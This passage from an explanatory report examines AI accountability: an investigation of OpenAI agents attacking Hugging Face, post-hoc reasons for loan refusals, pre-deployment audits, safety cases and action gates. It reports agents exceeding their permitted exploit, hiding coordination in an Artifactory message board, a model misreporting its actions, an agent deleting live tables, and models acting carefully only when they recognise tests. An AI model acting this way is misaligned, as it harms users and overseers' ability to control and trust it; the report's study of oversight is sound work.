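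These limits excluded human decisions that may have mattered as much as anything the agents did. OpenAI discloses that on 27 June, responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. An outside investigator might have asked what those employees knew and who could have overruled them, but the safeguards were outside the agreed scope.

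Even within the agreed dates, the researchers saw only one transcript from before 6 July. On that day, OpenAI replaced Artifactory with a fresh copy that contained none of the earlier messages. The researchers had to accept OpenAI's assurance that the missing period included no critical steps. OpenAI writes that it preserved the old system's storage, so the messages may still exist.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. It allowed them to publish 30 direct extracts from chains of thought, while their private version had more than 100. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The researchers changed the emphasis and tone of some passages after OpenAI's comments. They admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgement calls.

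Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, criticises OpenAI for not publishing the exact prompt. She also finds its report less technical than Hugging Face's, which includes code and evidence from the company's systems. Wijk and colleagues summarise the prompt as an instruction to use only the specified flaw, with a warning that other approaches would fail. Without the exact wording, outsiders can't judge how clearly the prompt prohibited what the agents did, or repeat the test under the same instructions.

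The researchers defend the access they had and call the exercise an "excellent precedent". They took no payment apart from the credits, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it in the report. OpenAI raised their limit on GPT-5.6 Sol from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and let them question nine of its researchers.

The growth of the sample supports this defence. A company trying to steer the findings would have had little reason to replace data covering about 30% of the relevant activity with data covering more than 90%. But the researchers could not compel OpenAI to provide the fuller data. On 3 August they offered to continue with the incomplete data as long as they could describe the gaps, and OpenAI at first chose that option.

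METR had called for much wider access in July. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data. In the most thorough investigations, developers would also remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI has kept the research model in restricted storage, so it could still let outside researchers run these tests under supervision.

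## Whether a reason given afterwards can justify a decision

Further tests might show why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but no result would justify the attack. In other cases, an organisation has a good argument for the outcome of a decision but little evidence of what produced it.

Take an invented case. A lender's scoring model gives an applicant 45 points when she needs 50, and the lender refuses her a loan without recording a reason. A week later she asks why. An employee gives her file to a language model, which writes that her debt repayments take up 45% of her income and that the lender's published limit is 40%. Both figures are correct, but the employee hasn't checked which of these happened in the scoring model:

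- It took off 10 points for her debts. Without that deduction she would have scored 55 and got the loan.
- It ignored her debts and took off 10 points for her postcode.

### The case against later reasons

On a strict view, the lender's explanation doesn't count. The argument runs as follows:

1. An accountable lender has to answer for the decision it made.
2. Answering for a decision means giving the reasons acted on, because the same refusal can be lawful for one reason and discriminatory for another.
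3. Anyone who already knows the result can choose reasons to suit it.
4. A reason produced afterwards therefore doesn't count.

The second premise matters most when a court has to decide who pays for a harm. Grozdanovski argues in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives* that a fair trial over harm from AI requires an explanation of the rationale behind the harmful decision, not just evidence that the company complied with technical standards. The article discusses a proposed EU directive on AI liability that the European Commission has since withdrawn, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

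A small calculation supports the third premise. Suppose the lender holds 20 facts about each applicant, and each fact independently has a 10% chance of looking unfavourable. The lender could then hold at least one fact against about 88% of applicants (1 − 0.9^20), including many whose loans it approved. This applicant's high debts are therefore weak evidence that her debts caused the refusal.

The premises show only that a later reason isn't, by itself, good evidence of what caused the decision. It could still be a good reason. If the applicant couldn't afford the repayments, lending to her would have been a mistake whatever factors the scoring model used. The conclusion also excludes too much. If an engineer examined the model's deductions and confirmed that it took off 10 points for debt, that explanation would be accurate even though it came later. A rule against all later reasons would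 discard the results of every successful post-hoc audit. A more defensible rule would exclude only later reasons that nobody has shown to be the basis of the decision.

### Justification without a known cause

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) reject the strict view's second premise. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their view, tools such as LIME are supposed to give motivating reasons but can't, partly because the surrogate explanation differs from one applicant to the next. They want organisations to offer normative reasons instead and let the public assess them.

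Babic and colleagues argue first that people can reasonably trust something without understanding it. Doctors recommend paracetamol although researchers still don't fully know how it relieves pain, and patients trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that approve drugs. Understanding can also reduce trust. In their hypothetical example, a simple, transparent program allocates donated organs fairly, except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car, so people who understood it would trust it less.

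They then compare reviewing an AI decision to hearing an appeal. An appeal judge checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and normally ignores the possibility that something else, such as sympathy for the police, motivated the decision. Evidence of a bribe would be an exception.

Babic and colleagues call a system justifiable if there is a sufficiently acceptable ethical justification for how it distributes benefits and harms. This justification doesn't claim to describe what caused a decision, so people can work it out afterwards. For example, a hospital that promised to treat the sickest flu patients first can check later whether it did. Babic and colleagues also think people should do this moral reasoning themselves, so the lender's employee couldn't just forward the language model's text. Somebody at the company would have to adopt the reason and defend it.

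This argument supports judging the loan refusal partly on its merits. The applicant can dispute the 40% limit whether or not it caused the refusal, and a company that has to publish such limits is easier to criticise. Babic and colleagues concede that people can produce false justifications but argue that requiring a justification at least gives critics something to examine.

The examples Babic and colleagues give show why causes still matter. Suppose the hospital refuses treatment to Black patients four times as often as to White patients. They write that this may be acceptable if the White patients were sicker, but perhaps not if staff were more likely to miss illness in Black patients. The hospital has to find out which it was. In another example, a program puts 50 older White patients in poor health ahead of 50 younger, healthier Black patients in a queue for kidneys. Babic and colleagues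 suggest that somebody might defend even this order if coin flips had produced it, though they doubt that chance is normally a good way to allocate organs. That defence would require showing that the process was random. The order itself is overwhelming evidence of another cause, because the probability of that racial order arising by chance is about 1 in 10^29.

The lender may therefore be able to justify refusing this applicant without knowing what the scoring model did, but it needs to know that to justify continuing to use the model. If the model deducts points for her postcode, the lender may also refuse her neighbour, who has no debts.

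The comparison with appeals has a weakness too. A trial judge usually gives reasons with the decision, and the appeal judge reviews those. The comparison supports judging a decision by its stated reasons, but it doesn't show that reasons written a week later are just as good.

### Generated reasons as evidence of norms

*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) makes a narrower claim for reasons given afterwards. It uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor explains its conduct to a forum that can question and judge it. The forum judges the explanation, not the hidden process behind the act. The paper concludes that a model's rationale is useful evidence even if it is post hoc, because it reveals which norms the model applies and may help an auditor trace them to the training data.

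They tested this with three open-weight models of 9 to 12 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on short moral rules about fairness and cheating, collected partly from Reddit, and another on self-interested reversals of those rules. They then gave the original models and both kinds of copy 100 dilemmas, such as whether an AI system working in human resources should reveal that favouritism had decided an appointment. The models ran with no added system prompt, with one that promoted honesty and fairness, or with one that pushed the other way. Two researchers classified a sample of the rationales without knowing which version of the model had written them.

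With no added prompt, rationales from the copy of LLaMA-3.2-11B trained on reversed rules were mainly self-interested in 85% of the sample. The original model's rationales mostly cited safety rules or moral principles. The phrase "protect reputation" appeared in nearly a tenth of the retrained copy's outputs. An auditor could notice a change like this by comparing many rationales from before and after an update.

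Each combination of model version and prompt had only 20 rationales, so 85% means 17 out of 20. The effect was also weaker in Qwen-3.5-9B, which still cited moral principles in about 70% of cases after the same training. Nguyen and colleagues add that a single language model wrote all the reversed rules, so the retrained copies may partly have picked up that model's style.

The system prompt affected the rationales at least as much as the training did. With the honesty prompt, all 20 sampled rationales from the retrained copy of LLaMA cited moral principles. With the opposite prompt, 17 of 20 rationales from the original model were self-interested. A lender could likewise tell a language model to cite affordability in every refusal letter. The letters would show what was in the prompt, but not why the lender refused each applicant.

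In the loan example, the language model that wrote the reason didn't produce the score, so its text is at most evidence of its own norms and instructions. The quality of the writing wouldn't help the applicant judge the reason either. In the experiments, the copies trained on reversed rules scored highest for setting out their position explicitly and consistently, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that such accounts are harder to contest.

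### The Chenery rule

American administrative law comes close to the strict view. Its main rule on later reasons comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise the company. The SEC approved a plan that gave other preferred shareholders stock in the new company but gave the managers only their purchase price plus 4% interest. It said courts had already barred managers from making such purchases, even openly and at a fair price.

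The Supreme Court found that those decisions contained no such bar. The SEC then argued that its long experience with reorganisations justified the order. The Court accepted that the SEC might have been able to make the order on that basis, but the SEC hadn't done so. The order had to be judged by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

The rule protects a division of authority. Congress had given the SEC, not the courts, the job of deciding what was fair to investors. If the judges had upheld the order on a ground the SEC hadn't chosen, they would have been making that decision themselves. They also needed to know the SEC's grounds to review them. Justice Black objected in dissent that the Court was sending the case back merely so that the SEC could rewrite its opinion. He was partly right, since the SEC reached the same result with a fuller explanation, and the US Supreme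 Court upheld it in 1947.

The US Supreme Court applied the rule to a much larger decision in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020). In 2017 the department had ended a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the country as children. The acting secretary gave a brief explanation, and her successor added reasons nine months later. The Court considered only the original grounds and found them inadequate. One of its concerns was that the public and the courts can't respond properly if the grounds keep changing. Justice Kavanaugh disagreed. According to the Federalist Society, he thought the successor's memorandum explained the decision reasonably and that the Court should have considered it.

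Under the rule, an agency can still explain its original reasons more fully, or make a new decision for new reasons and follow the required procedure again. Courts can also uphold an order despite a bad explanation if the law allowed no other result. The rule applies only to agencies. As *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out, the Supreme Court regularly upholds legislation on grounds that Congress never stated, and an appeals court may affirm a lower court's judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons.

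That treatment of lower courts is a better precedent for Babic and colleagues than their own comparison, because it lets a decision stand on a reason supplied later. In *Chenery*, the Court explained that sending a case back would be wasteful if the appeal court could supply the correct ground itself. An appeal court can't do so if the judgment depends on a fact that only a jury may find. The precedent therefore fits discretionary decisions less well than those with one correct answer, such as whether a loan would break a fixed legal limit.

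*Chenery* also doesn't guarantee that the recorded reasons were the real ones. Courts normally accept an agency's contemporaneous explanation without investigating what moved its officials. They can make an exception for pretexts, as the Supreme Court did in 2019 when it rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. So if an agency had a language model attach reasons to every decision as it was made, those reasons could be rationalisations and still meet the timing requirement, unless somebody exposed them.

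### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right in case C-203/22 in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so the refusal made little sense to her.

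According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its judgment, a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The word "actually" excludes a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. But the company can give the explanation after the decision, since people usually ask for it once they know the result.

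The Vienna court handling the case had held that the customer should receive, among other things, the data processed and the mathematical formula behind the score, as the Geneva banking-law centre CDBF reports. The CJEU considered that an algorithm alone isn't an intelligible explanation. It suggested that a company could tell people how much different data would have changed the result, which amounts to reporting a counterfactual test. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

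A what-if statement can be true and still hide an important cause. Suppose the scoring model did deduct 10 points for the applicant's postcode and added one point for every €1,000 of income. The lender could truthfully tell her that another €5,000 of income would have got her the loan. She would also have got it with a different postcode. If the lender mentioned only income, it would fail to explain how it had used her data.

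The GDPR right covers decisions that a company makes solely by automated means. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on the output of a high-risk system, a category that includes systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. A person can ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so it would matter most if an employee had made the final decision on the loan.

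It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. Read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026, because it isn't in the chapter on high-risk systems that the Digital Omnibus postponed. However, that chapter contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and for credit assessment these apply only from 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until then, so nobody can use Article 86 against lenders.

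### American rules on refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant who is refused credit to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The lender can include the reasons in the notice or tell the applicant how to ask for them. It must give the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

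The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. A lender can't leave out a principal reason because it would seem odd to the applicant. It doesn't have to explain why the factor counted against her. The commentary also accepts different ways of finding the principal reasons in a scoring system. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The results can differ:

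| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 35 | 38 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 20 | 32 |

The applicant is furthest behind on debt when compared with people who narrowly passed (15 points, against 10 for credit history), but furthest behind on credit history when compared with all applicants (22 points, against 18 for debt). An honest letter could list either factor first, since the model scored both, but it could not include a factor that the model never scored.

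In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a circular stating that these duties also apply to lenders that use complex algorithms. The circular warned that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that a lender must be able to check their accuracy. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should check whether the circular still represents its position. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the circular.

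### The refused loan under each standard

The language model's explanation cited debt, and the lender recorded no reason when it refused the loan. *Chenery* doesn't bind private lenders, so its row describes the case as if a US government agency had made the decision.

| Standard | If the model deducted points for debt | If the model deducted points for postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Strict view, as first stated | Fails | Fails |
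| Strict view, allowing confirmed reasons | Passes once somebody has confirmed the deduction | Fails |
| Babic and colleagues | Passes if people accept the 40% limit and somebody at the lender defends it | May pass for this refusal, but the lender would struggle to defend the model |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Counts as evidence of the writing model's norms | Counts as the same evidence |
| *Chenery* | Fails, unless the agency makes a new decision | Fails, unless the agency makes a new decision |
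| GDPR, after C-203/22 | Passes if the lender also explains how it used her data | Fails |
| Article 86, where it applies | Passes if the lender also explains the system's role | Probably fails |
| Regulation B | Passes if debt was a principal reason and the letter includes any others | Fails |

The GDPR and Regulation B allow the lender to write its explanation after the refusal, but the explanation must describe what the scoring model did. Under *Chenery*, an agency can lose because it gave no reason at the time, even if its later explanation is accurate. That would seem harsh if the agency could prove the deduction for debt from its records, and a court might treat such proof as part of the original grounds. The court would be much less likely to accept a reason that a language model picked out of the file a week later.

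To find out which column applies, the lender needs the scoring model that it used to refuse the loan and the data that went into it. With a simple points system, an employee could read off the deduction for debt. With a more complex model, the lender would have to test how changing the applicant's debt and postcode affects the result. If the lender has replaced the model and kept no record of the deductions, it can still defend the 40% limit, but it can't show that the limit played any part in the decision to refuse her.

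## Audits before deployment

The lender looked for a reason after it had refused the loan, which let it choose whichever fact in the file looked worst. In a pre-deployment audit, the auditor writes down what the system is allowed to do, how the tests will run and how many failures are too many before running the tests, so a bad result is harder to explain away.

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the results of pre-release tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest with users about what it had done than its predecessor, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. Such a comparison can justify holding a model back, but it doesn't establish how much deception is too much. Under a rule that each model must be at least as honest as the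 last, a very dishonest model would pass if its predecessor was even less honest.

### An audit of the table-deleting agent

Suppose the company that provides the retailer's agent has rewritten the system prompt and wants to sell the new version widely. It hires an outside auditor, who writes the following protocol before running anything:

| Item | What the auditor fixes in advance |
|---|---|
| Scope | One model version, one system prompt, one set of tools and one job, which is freeing storage overnight |
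| Access | Full transcripts, the system prompt, the agent's permissions and the database's own records |
| Permitted behaviour | The agent may delete a table if no program has used it for 90 days and a backup exists elsewhere. Otherwise it must ask |
| Failure | Any command that makes a live table unavailable, including emptying or renaming it, even if somebody can restore it |
| Tests | 30,000 ordinary jobs, plus 600 on databases that resemble the retailer's |
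| Threshold | No failures in the ordinary jobs and at most two in the other 600 |
| Repeats | One attempt. A changed agent counts as a new agent and faces new databases |

The auditor needs this much access because testing a system only through its inputs and outputs is the weakest method. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) notes that such tests can show that a system treats two inputs differently but reveal very little about why. The auditor also keeps the test databases secret from the provider. Manheim and colleagues cite the case of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, in which OpenAI had undisclosed access to the questions and many of the answers. They warn that such access can invalidate a benchmark even if the developer never trains on the questions.

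The agent passes all 30,000 ordinary jobs but deletes a live table in three of the other 600. The provider objects that the database timed out during one run, that a backup existed in another, and that the prompt was vague in the third. Each objection has some merit, and accepting all three would leave no failures. But the protocol counts a deletion as a failure even if the table can be restored, and it makes no exception for timeouts or vague prompts. The provider can still argue that these rules were bad, but it then has to explain why it accepted them.

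The agent therefore fails the audit for databases like the retailer's. The auditor could still approve a limited release in which the agent recommends deletions and a person carries them out. The approval would lapse if the provider changed the model, the prompt or the tools, and the provider would have to report any harmful deletion within a day.

Fixed criteria can also be too narrow. If the agent had left every table alone but emailed the customer list to a stranger, it would have passed. An auditor should still report such a discovery and note that the protocol didn't anticipate it. Manheim and colleagues suggest that developers also predict a model's abilities before training and compare the predictions with the results. A model that can do much more than its developer expected deserves more caution, even if it passes every test.

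### Rare failures

Suppose the agent deletes a live table in one of every 10,000 ordinary jobs. The retailer runs one job a night, so it could expect an accident about once in 27 years. If the provider's customers together run 5,000 jobs a night, the provider could expect one every two days. The provider therefore has to look for failures far rarer than any single customer would worry about.

A test of 1,000 ordinary jobs would probably miss this fault:

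P(at least one failure) = 1 − 0.9999^1,000 = 9.5%

The auditor needs about 30,000 clean tests to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is no more than one in 10,000. This figure comes from the same formula as the limits for clean reruns. If each test takes five minutes, running them one after another takes 104 days, or about a day with 100 copies of the agent working in parallel.

Good agents will sometimes fail this test. An agent that deletes a live table once in 100,000 jobs is ten times better than the target, but it still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 jobs. Its provider will want another attempt, but unlimited attempts would also help bad agents. An agent that only just misses the target has a 5% chance of passing a single attempt and a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. A fairer protocol would run about 47,400 jobs and allow one failure, which gives the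 same 95% limit. The better agent would then pass about 92% of the time instead of 74%.

Ordinary jobs are an inefficient way to find this fault, because most of them involve databases where the agent is unlikely to go wrong. In the earlier example, the agent deleted customers_v2 in 2% of runs on the retailer's database. If one ordinary job in 200 involves a similar database, and the agent makes no mistakes elsewhere, then:

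overall rate = share of risky jobs × failure rate in risky jobs = 0.5% × 2% = 0.01%

The rate is still one in 10,000. But 149 tests on risky databases have the same 95% chance of revealing the fault as 30,000 ordinary jobs.

To convert the 2% into the rate customers will experience, the auditor has to know how common such databases are, and the provider may only be able to guess. If one job in 20 involves one, the overall rate is one in 1,000. The test databases may also be harder than real ones, for example if the auditor gives every table a near-identical twin. A clean result on risky databases gives no information about dangers that nobody thought of, such as a live table with "temp" in its name. The 30,000 ordinary jobs give some protection against those.

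### Proving that the rule came first

Outsiders may not trust an organisation's word that it fixed its rule in advance. Kroll and colleagues propose that it publish a cryptographic commitment, which they compare to a sealed document in a safe place. A simple version uses the same kind of hash function as a tamper-evident log. Let R be the text of the rule, k a long random number called the opening key, and H the hash function:

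commitment = H(k joined to R)

The organisation publishes the commitment and keeps R and k secret. The commitment doesn't reveal the rule, but the organisation can no longer replace it with another. If a court later asks for the rule, the organisation hands over R and k, and the court repeats the calculation to check that the result matches the commitment. The agent's auditor could commit to the hidden test databases in the same way. This would prevent the auditor from swapping them later, while still hiding them from the provider beforehand.

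Decisions that involve chance need a further safeguard. Kroll and colleagues' main example is the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the United States offers 50,000 residence visas a year to people from underrepresented countries. The lottery software apparently took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw to check it. A dishonest official could run such a program until a chosen applicant won. An applicant with a 1% chance in each run would have a 95% chance of winning at least once in 300 runs.

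Their proposal for the lottery works roughly as follows:

1. Long before the draw, the State Department publishes a commitment to its software and another to a secret random number.
2. Once it has the applications, it publishes a commitment to them as well.
3. Outsiders produce a public random number, for instance by drawing balls at a ceremony.
4. The software combines the two numbers with each applicant's details to make a seed, and uses the seeds to rank the applicants.
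5. The department publishes the results with a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that anyone can check, and it shows that the committed software, applications and numbers lead to exactly these results without revealing the applicants' data.

Neither the department nor the people at the ceremony can steer the draw, because the department fixed its number before the public one existed and the people at the ceremony don't know the department's number.

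The proof establishes what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, meaning that the department chose its rule in advance and applied it consistently. They say this doesn't make the rule a good one. A lender could use the same method to prove that it had deducted ten points from every applicant in the north of a city. A proof can cover some fairness questions if somebody defines them precisely, such as whether a credit score would stay the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. But a model could pass that test and still discriminate through a feature closely linked to gender. The lottery proof also doesn't show that every application came from a real person, and Kroll and colleagues note that an operator could add invented ones.

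Commitments could also help reveal that a provider changed its system after an audit. In many US jurisdictions, officials may use voting software only after a federal commission has tested it. According to Kroll and colleagues, officials have often run updated, uncertified versions because they wanted bug fixes or new functions. The agent's provider might do the same for equally innocent reasons. Proving each run of a large language model would be far too slow for everyday use, but committing to the model, prompt and tools takes very little computation. After an accident, the retailer could at least check whether the provider had handed over the same files that the auditor tested.

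### Safety cases

Test results alone don't show that the agent is safe enough to use, since that also depends on what happens when it fails. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models use safety cases to justify both building and deploying a system. It takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk.

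A safety case for the agent might claim that customers can let it clean up their databases overnight, and support this with three narrower claims:

- The agent tries to delete a live table in no more than one job in 10,000. The evidence is the 30,000 clean tests.
- The database blocks at least 99% of those attempts. The evidence is a test of its permissions.
- If a deletion goes through, the customer can restore the table within an hour. The evidence is a recovery drill.

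The first two figures, multiplied together, appear to limit completed deletions to one in a million jobs, but multiplying them is valid only if the two failures are independent. Customers with confusing databases might switch off the block because it keeps interrupting the agent, and then the block would be missing where it is most likely to be needed. The third claim can fail at the same time if one command deletes both the data and the backups, as happened at PocketOS. Writing out the argument lets a critic look for such links before release.

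On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It therefore asked first for documentation that might fall short of a safety case.

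*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes how OpenAI wants to review training runs. A documented safety case covers how the company trains the model to behave as intended, and how it contains and monitors it. A second person writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, might invalidate the case, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every affected run.

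This procedure would make it harder for a team to ignore awkward evidence, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. Its scope is also narrow, since the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model by employees or the public, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases, and described a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to use by employees, and again before release to outsiders.

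OpenAI had little time to put the guidelines into practice before training restarted. It had paused work on its most capable models in September after one of them gained limited internet access. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, so a safety case that relied on the system's security would have needed another review.

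### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can examine a safety case much better if they can see the evidence behind it. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as its employees, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI was still finalising the contracts on 9 October. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

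thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives most detail on Apollo, which is to have six people working within OpenAI for four months. Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

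Stating the claims first makes the assessment harder to reinterpret. One clear transcript of an attempt during internal use would refute the third claim. The fourth claim is much less precise, because Apollo and OpenAI would have to agree on what share of cases a monitor must catch for the reasoning to count as detectable.

Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. These terms are better than giving OpenAI a general right to edit, but they still let OpenAI withhold evidence that readers would need to check the conclusions.

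thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI says the evaluators receive "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what each assessment needs, which is less than employee-level access. The company presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. If Apollo's four months began at signing, its work will continue until about March 2027, so the agreements have yet to show how OpenAI treats an unfavourable report.

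The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be assessed before sale. As Verma and colleagues explain, a provider must show that its system meets the Act's requirements, register it in an EU database and sign a declaration of conformity. In some cases an independent organisation, called a notified body, carries out the assessment. Like the Act's logging duties, these requirements do not apply yet.

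### How a passed audit can mislead

People may use a system differently from the way the auditor tested it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that when employees began using a model designed for very long tasks, it failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole task, and then restored limited access. A gradual release like this limits the damage from a gap in the tests, but some users still encounter the failure first. It also depends on checks that run while the system is in use.

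New tools can make an old audit result irrelevant even if the model stays the same. Manheim and colleagues recall that people assumed text-only models couldn't carry out multi-step projects. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT linked several copies of a model together and had them do so. No internal audit of the model had tested for this. The table-deleting agent would also need a new audit if somebody gave it access to email. Making approval lapse whenever the tools change covers only the changes a provider knows about, and customers can add their own tools. Manheim and colleagues want auditors to examine the development process as well as the finished model, under a standing board that keeps the methods up to date.

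Some systems behave better when they recognise a test. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose engine software defeated official emissions tests. A model could do something similar without anyone designing it to. If the agent recognised 80% of the auditor's 30,000 ordinary jobs as tests and was careful only in those, only the other 6,000 would show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The 95% limit would then be one failure in 2,000 jobs instead of one in 10,000.

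In its guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block progress. However, a model may recognise a test without writing this down, and training that penalises it for mentioning tests could teach it to leave this out. To reduce this risk, the guidelines recommend hiding the model's reasoning from the automated graders that score the model in training. An auditor can also build tests from real customers' jobs, with personal details removed, so that the agent has fewer clues that it is being tested.

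Auditors who depend on the developer may miss problems or struggle to publish them. Verma and colleagues write that outsiders don't regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. Insiders who raise concerns can also be overruled. In *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, DT Next carries a New York Times report that two employees warned executives about poor monitoring of models during testing, months before the attack on Hugging Face. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. Giving the head of safety a veto might have helped, if that person had been willing to delay a release.

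Outside auditors rely on employees who will talk to them. Shortly before 9 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that Wang had co-led the safety cases programme and that Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information and denies that it fired them for raising concerns. The three say they followed the working norms of the time, and they fear the dismissals will weaken accountability to third parties. Even if OpenAI is right about the breach, its remaining staff may now be more cautious with Apollo's team.

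Manheim and colleagues propose an independent audit standards board. They point out that financial auditors get comprehensive access to a company while keeping its secrets, and that the US Food and Drug Administration inspects drug makers and publishes the results. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form their own standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Such a body could agree on common tests sooner than a public board, but Manheim and colleagues argue that industry-led standards lack credibility because the audited companies would also decide what counts as a pass.

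## Checks and records made at the moment of action

Even if the auditor approves the table-deleting agent only to recommend deletions, a real-time check still has to enforce that limit every night.

### How an action gate works

An action gate is a separate program that sits between an agent and its tools. On the night of the deletion, a gate would have worked as follows:

1. The model proposes a command to delete customers_v2. The scaffolding sends the command to the gate instead of the database.
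2. The gate collects the facts it needs. It asks the database when any program last used the table, and asks the backup system whether a copy exists.
3. It tests the command against written rules, such as the auditor's requirements of 90 days without use and a separate backup.
4. It records the command, the facts, the version of the rules, the verdict and the time.
5. It runs the command, holds it for a person or refuses it. If a person decides, the gate also records who they were, what they decided and what the screen showed them.

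The gate has to get its facts from the database and the backup system. If it relied on the model for the date the table was last used, any mistake by the model would carry over into the check. The facts can also go out of date, so the gate should repeat the test just before it runs the command. If the agent proposes a deletion at 1am and an engineer approves it at 9am, a program may have started using the table in between.

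### What a recorded verdict proves

Suppose the gate had allowed the deletion because the database wrongly reported that customers_v2 had been idle for a year. An engineer could apply the same version of the rules to the recorded facts and get the same result without running the model. The record would be much better evidence of why the deletion went ahead than the agent's reply the next morning, because the gate had to apply those rules to those facts before the command could run. The agent's remark about a duplicate came after the deletion, so it played no part in allowing it.

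The record wouldn't show why the model proposed the deletion, so the engineer would still need counterfactual tests for that. Like any other log, the record would also need tamper-evident storage.

An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that a policy layer, not the model's own reasoning, should make and record these decisions. It recommends recording the agent's identity and owner, the permissions in force at that moment, and the documents and messages the agent had received. It also recommends recording whether each document or message influenced the decision, but a log can't show this because it records only what the agent received and when.

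### Exact rules for investment advice

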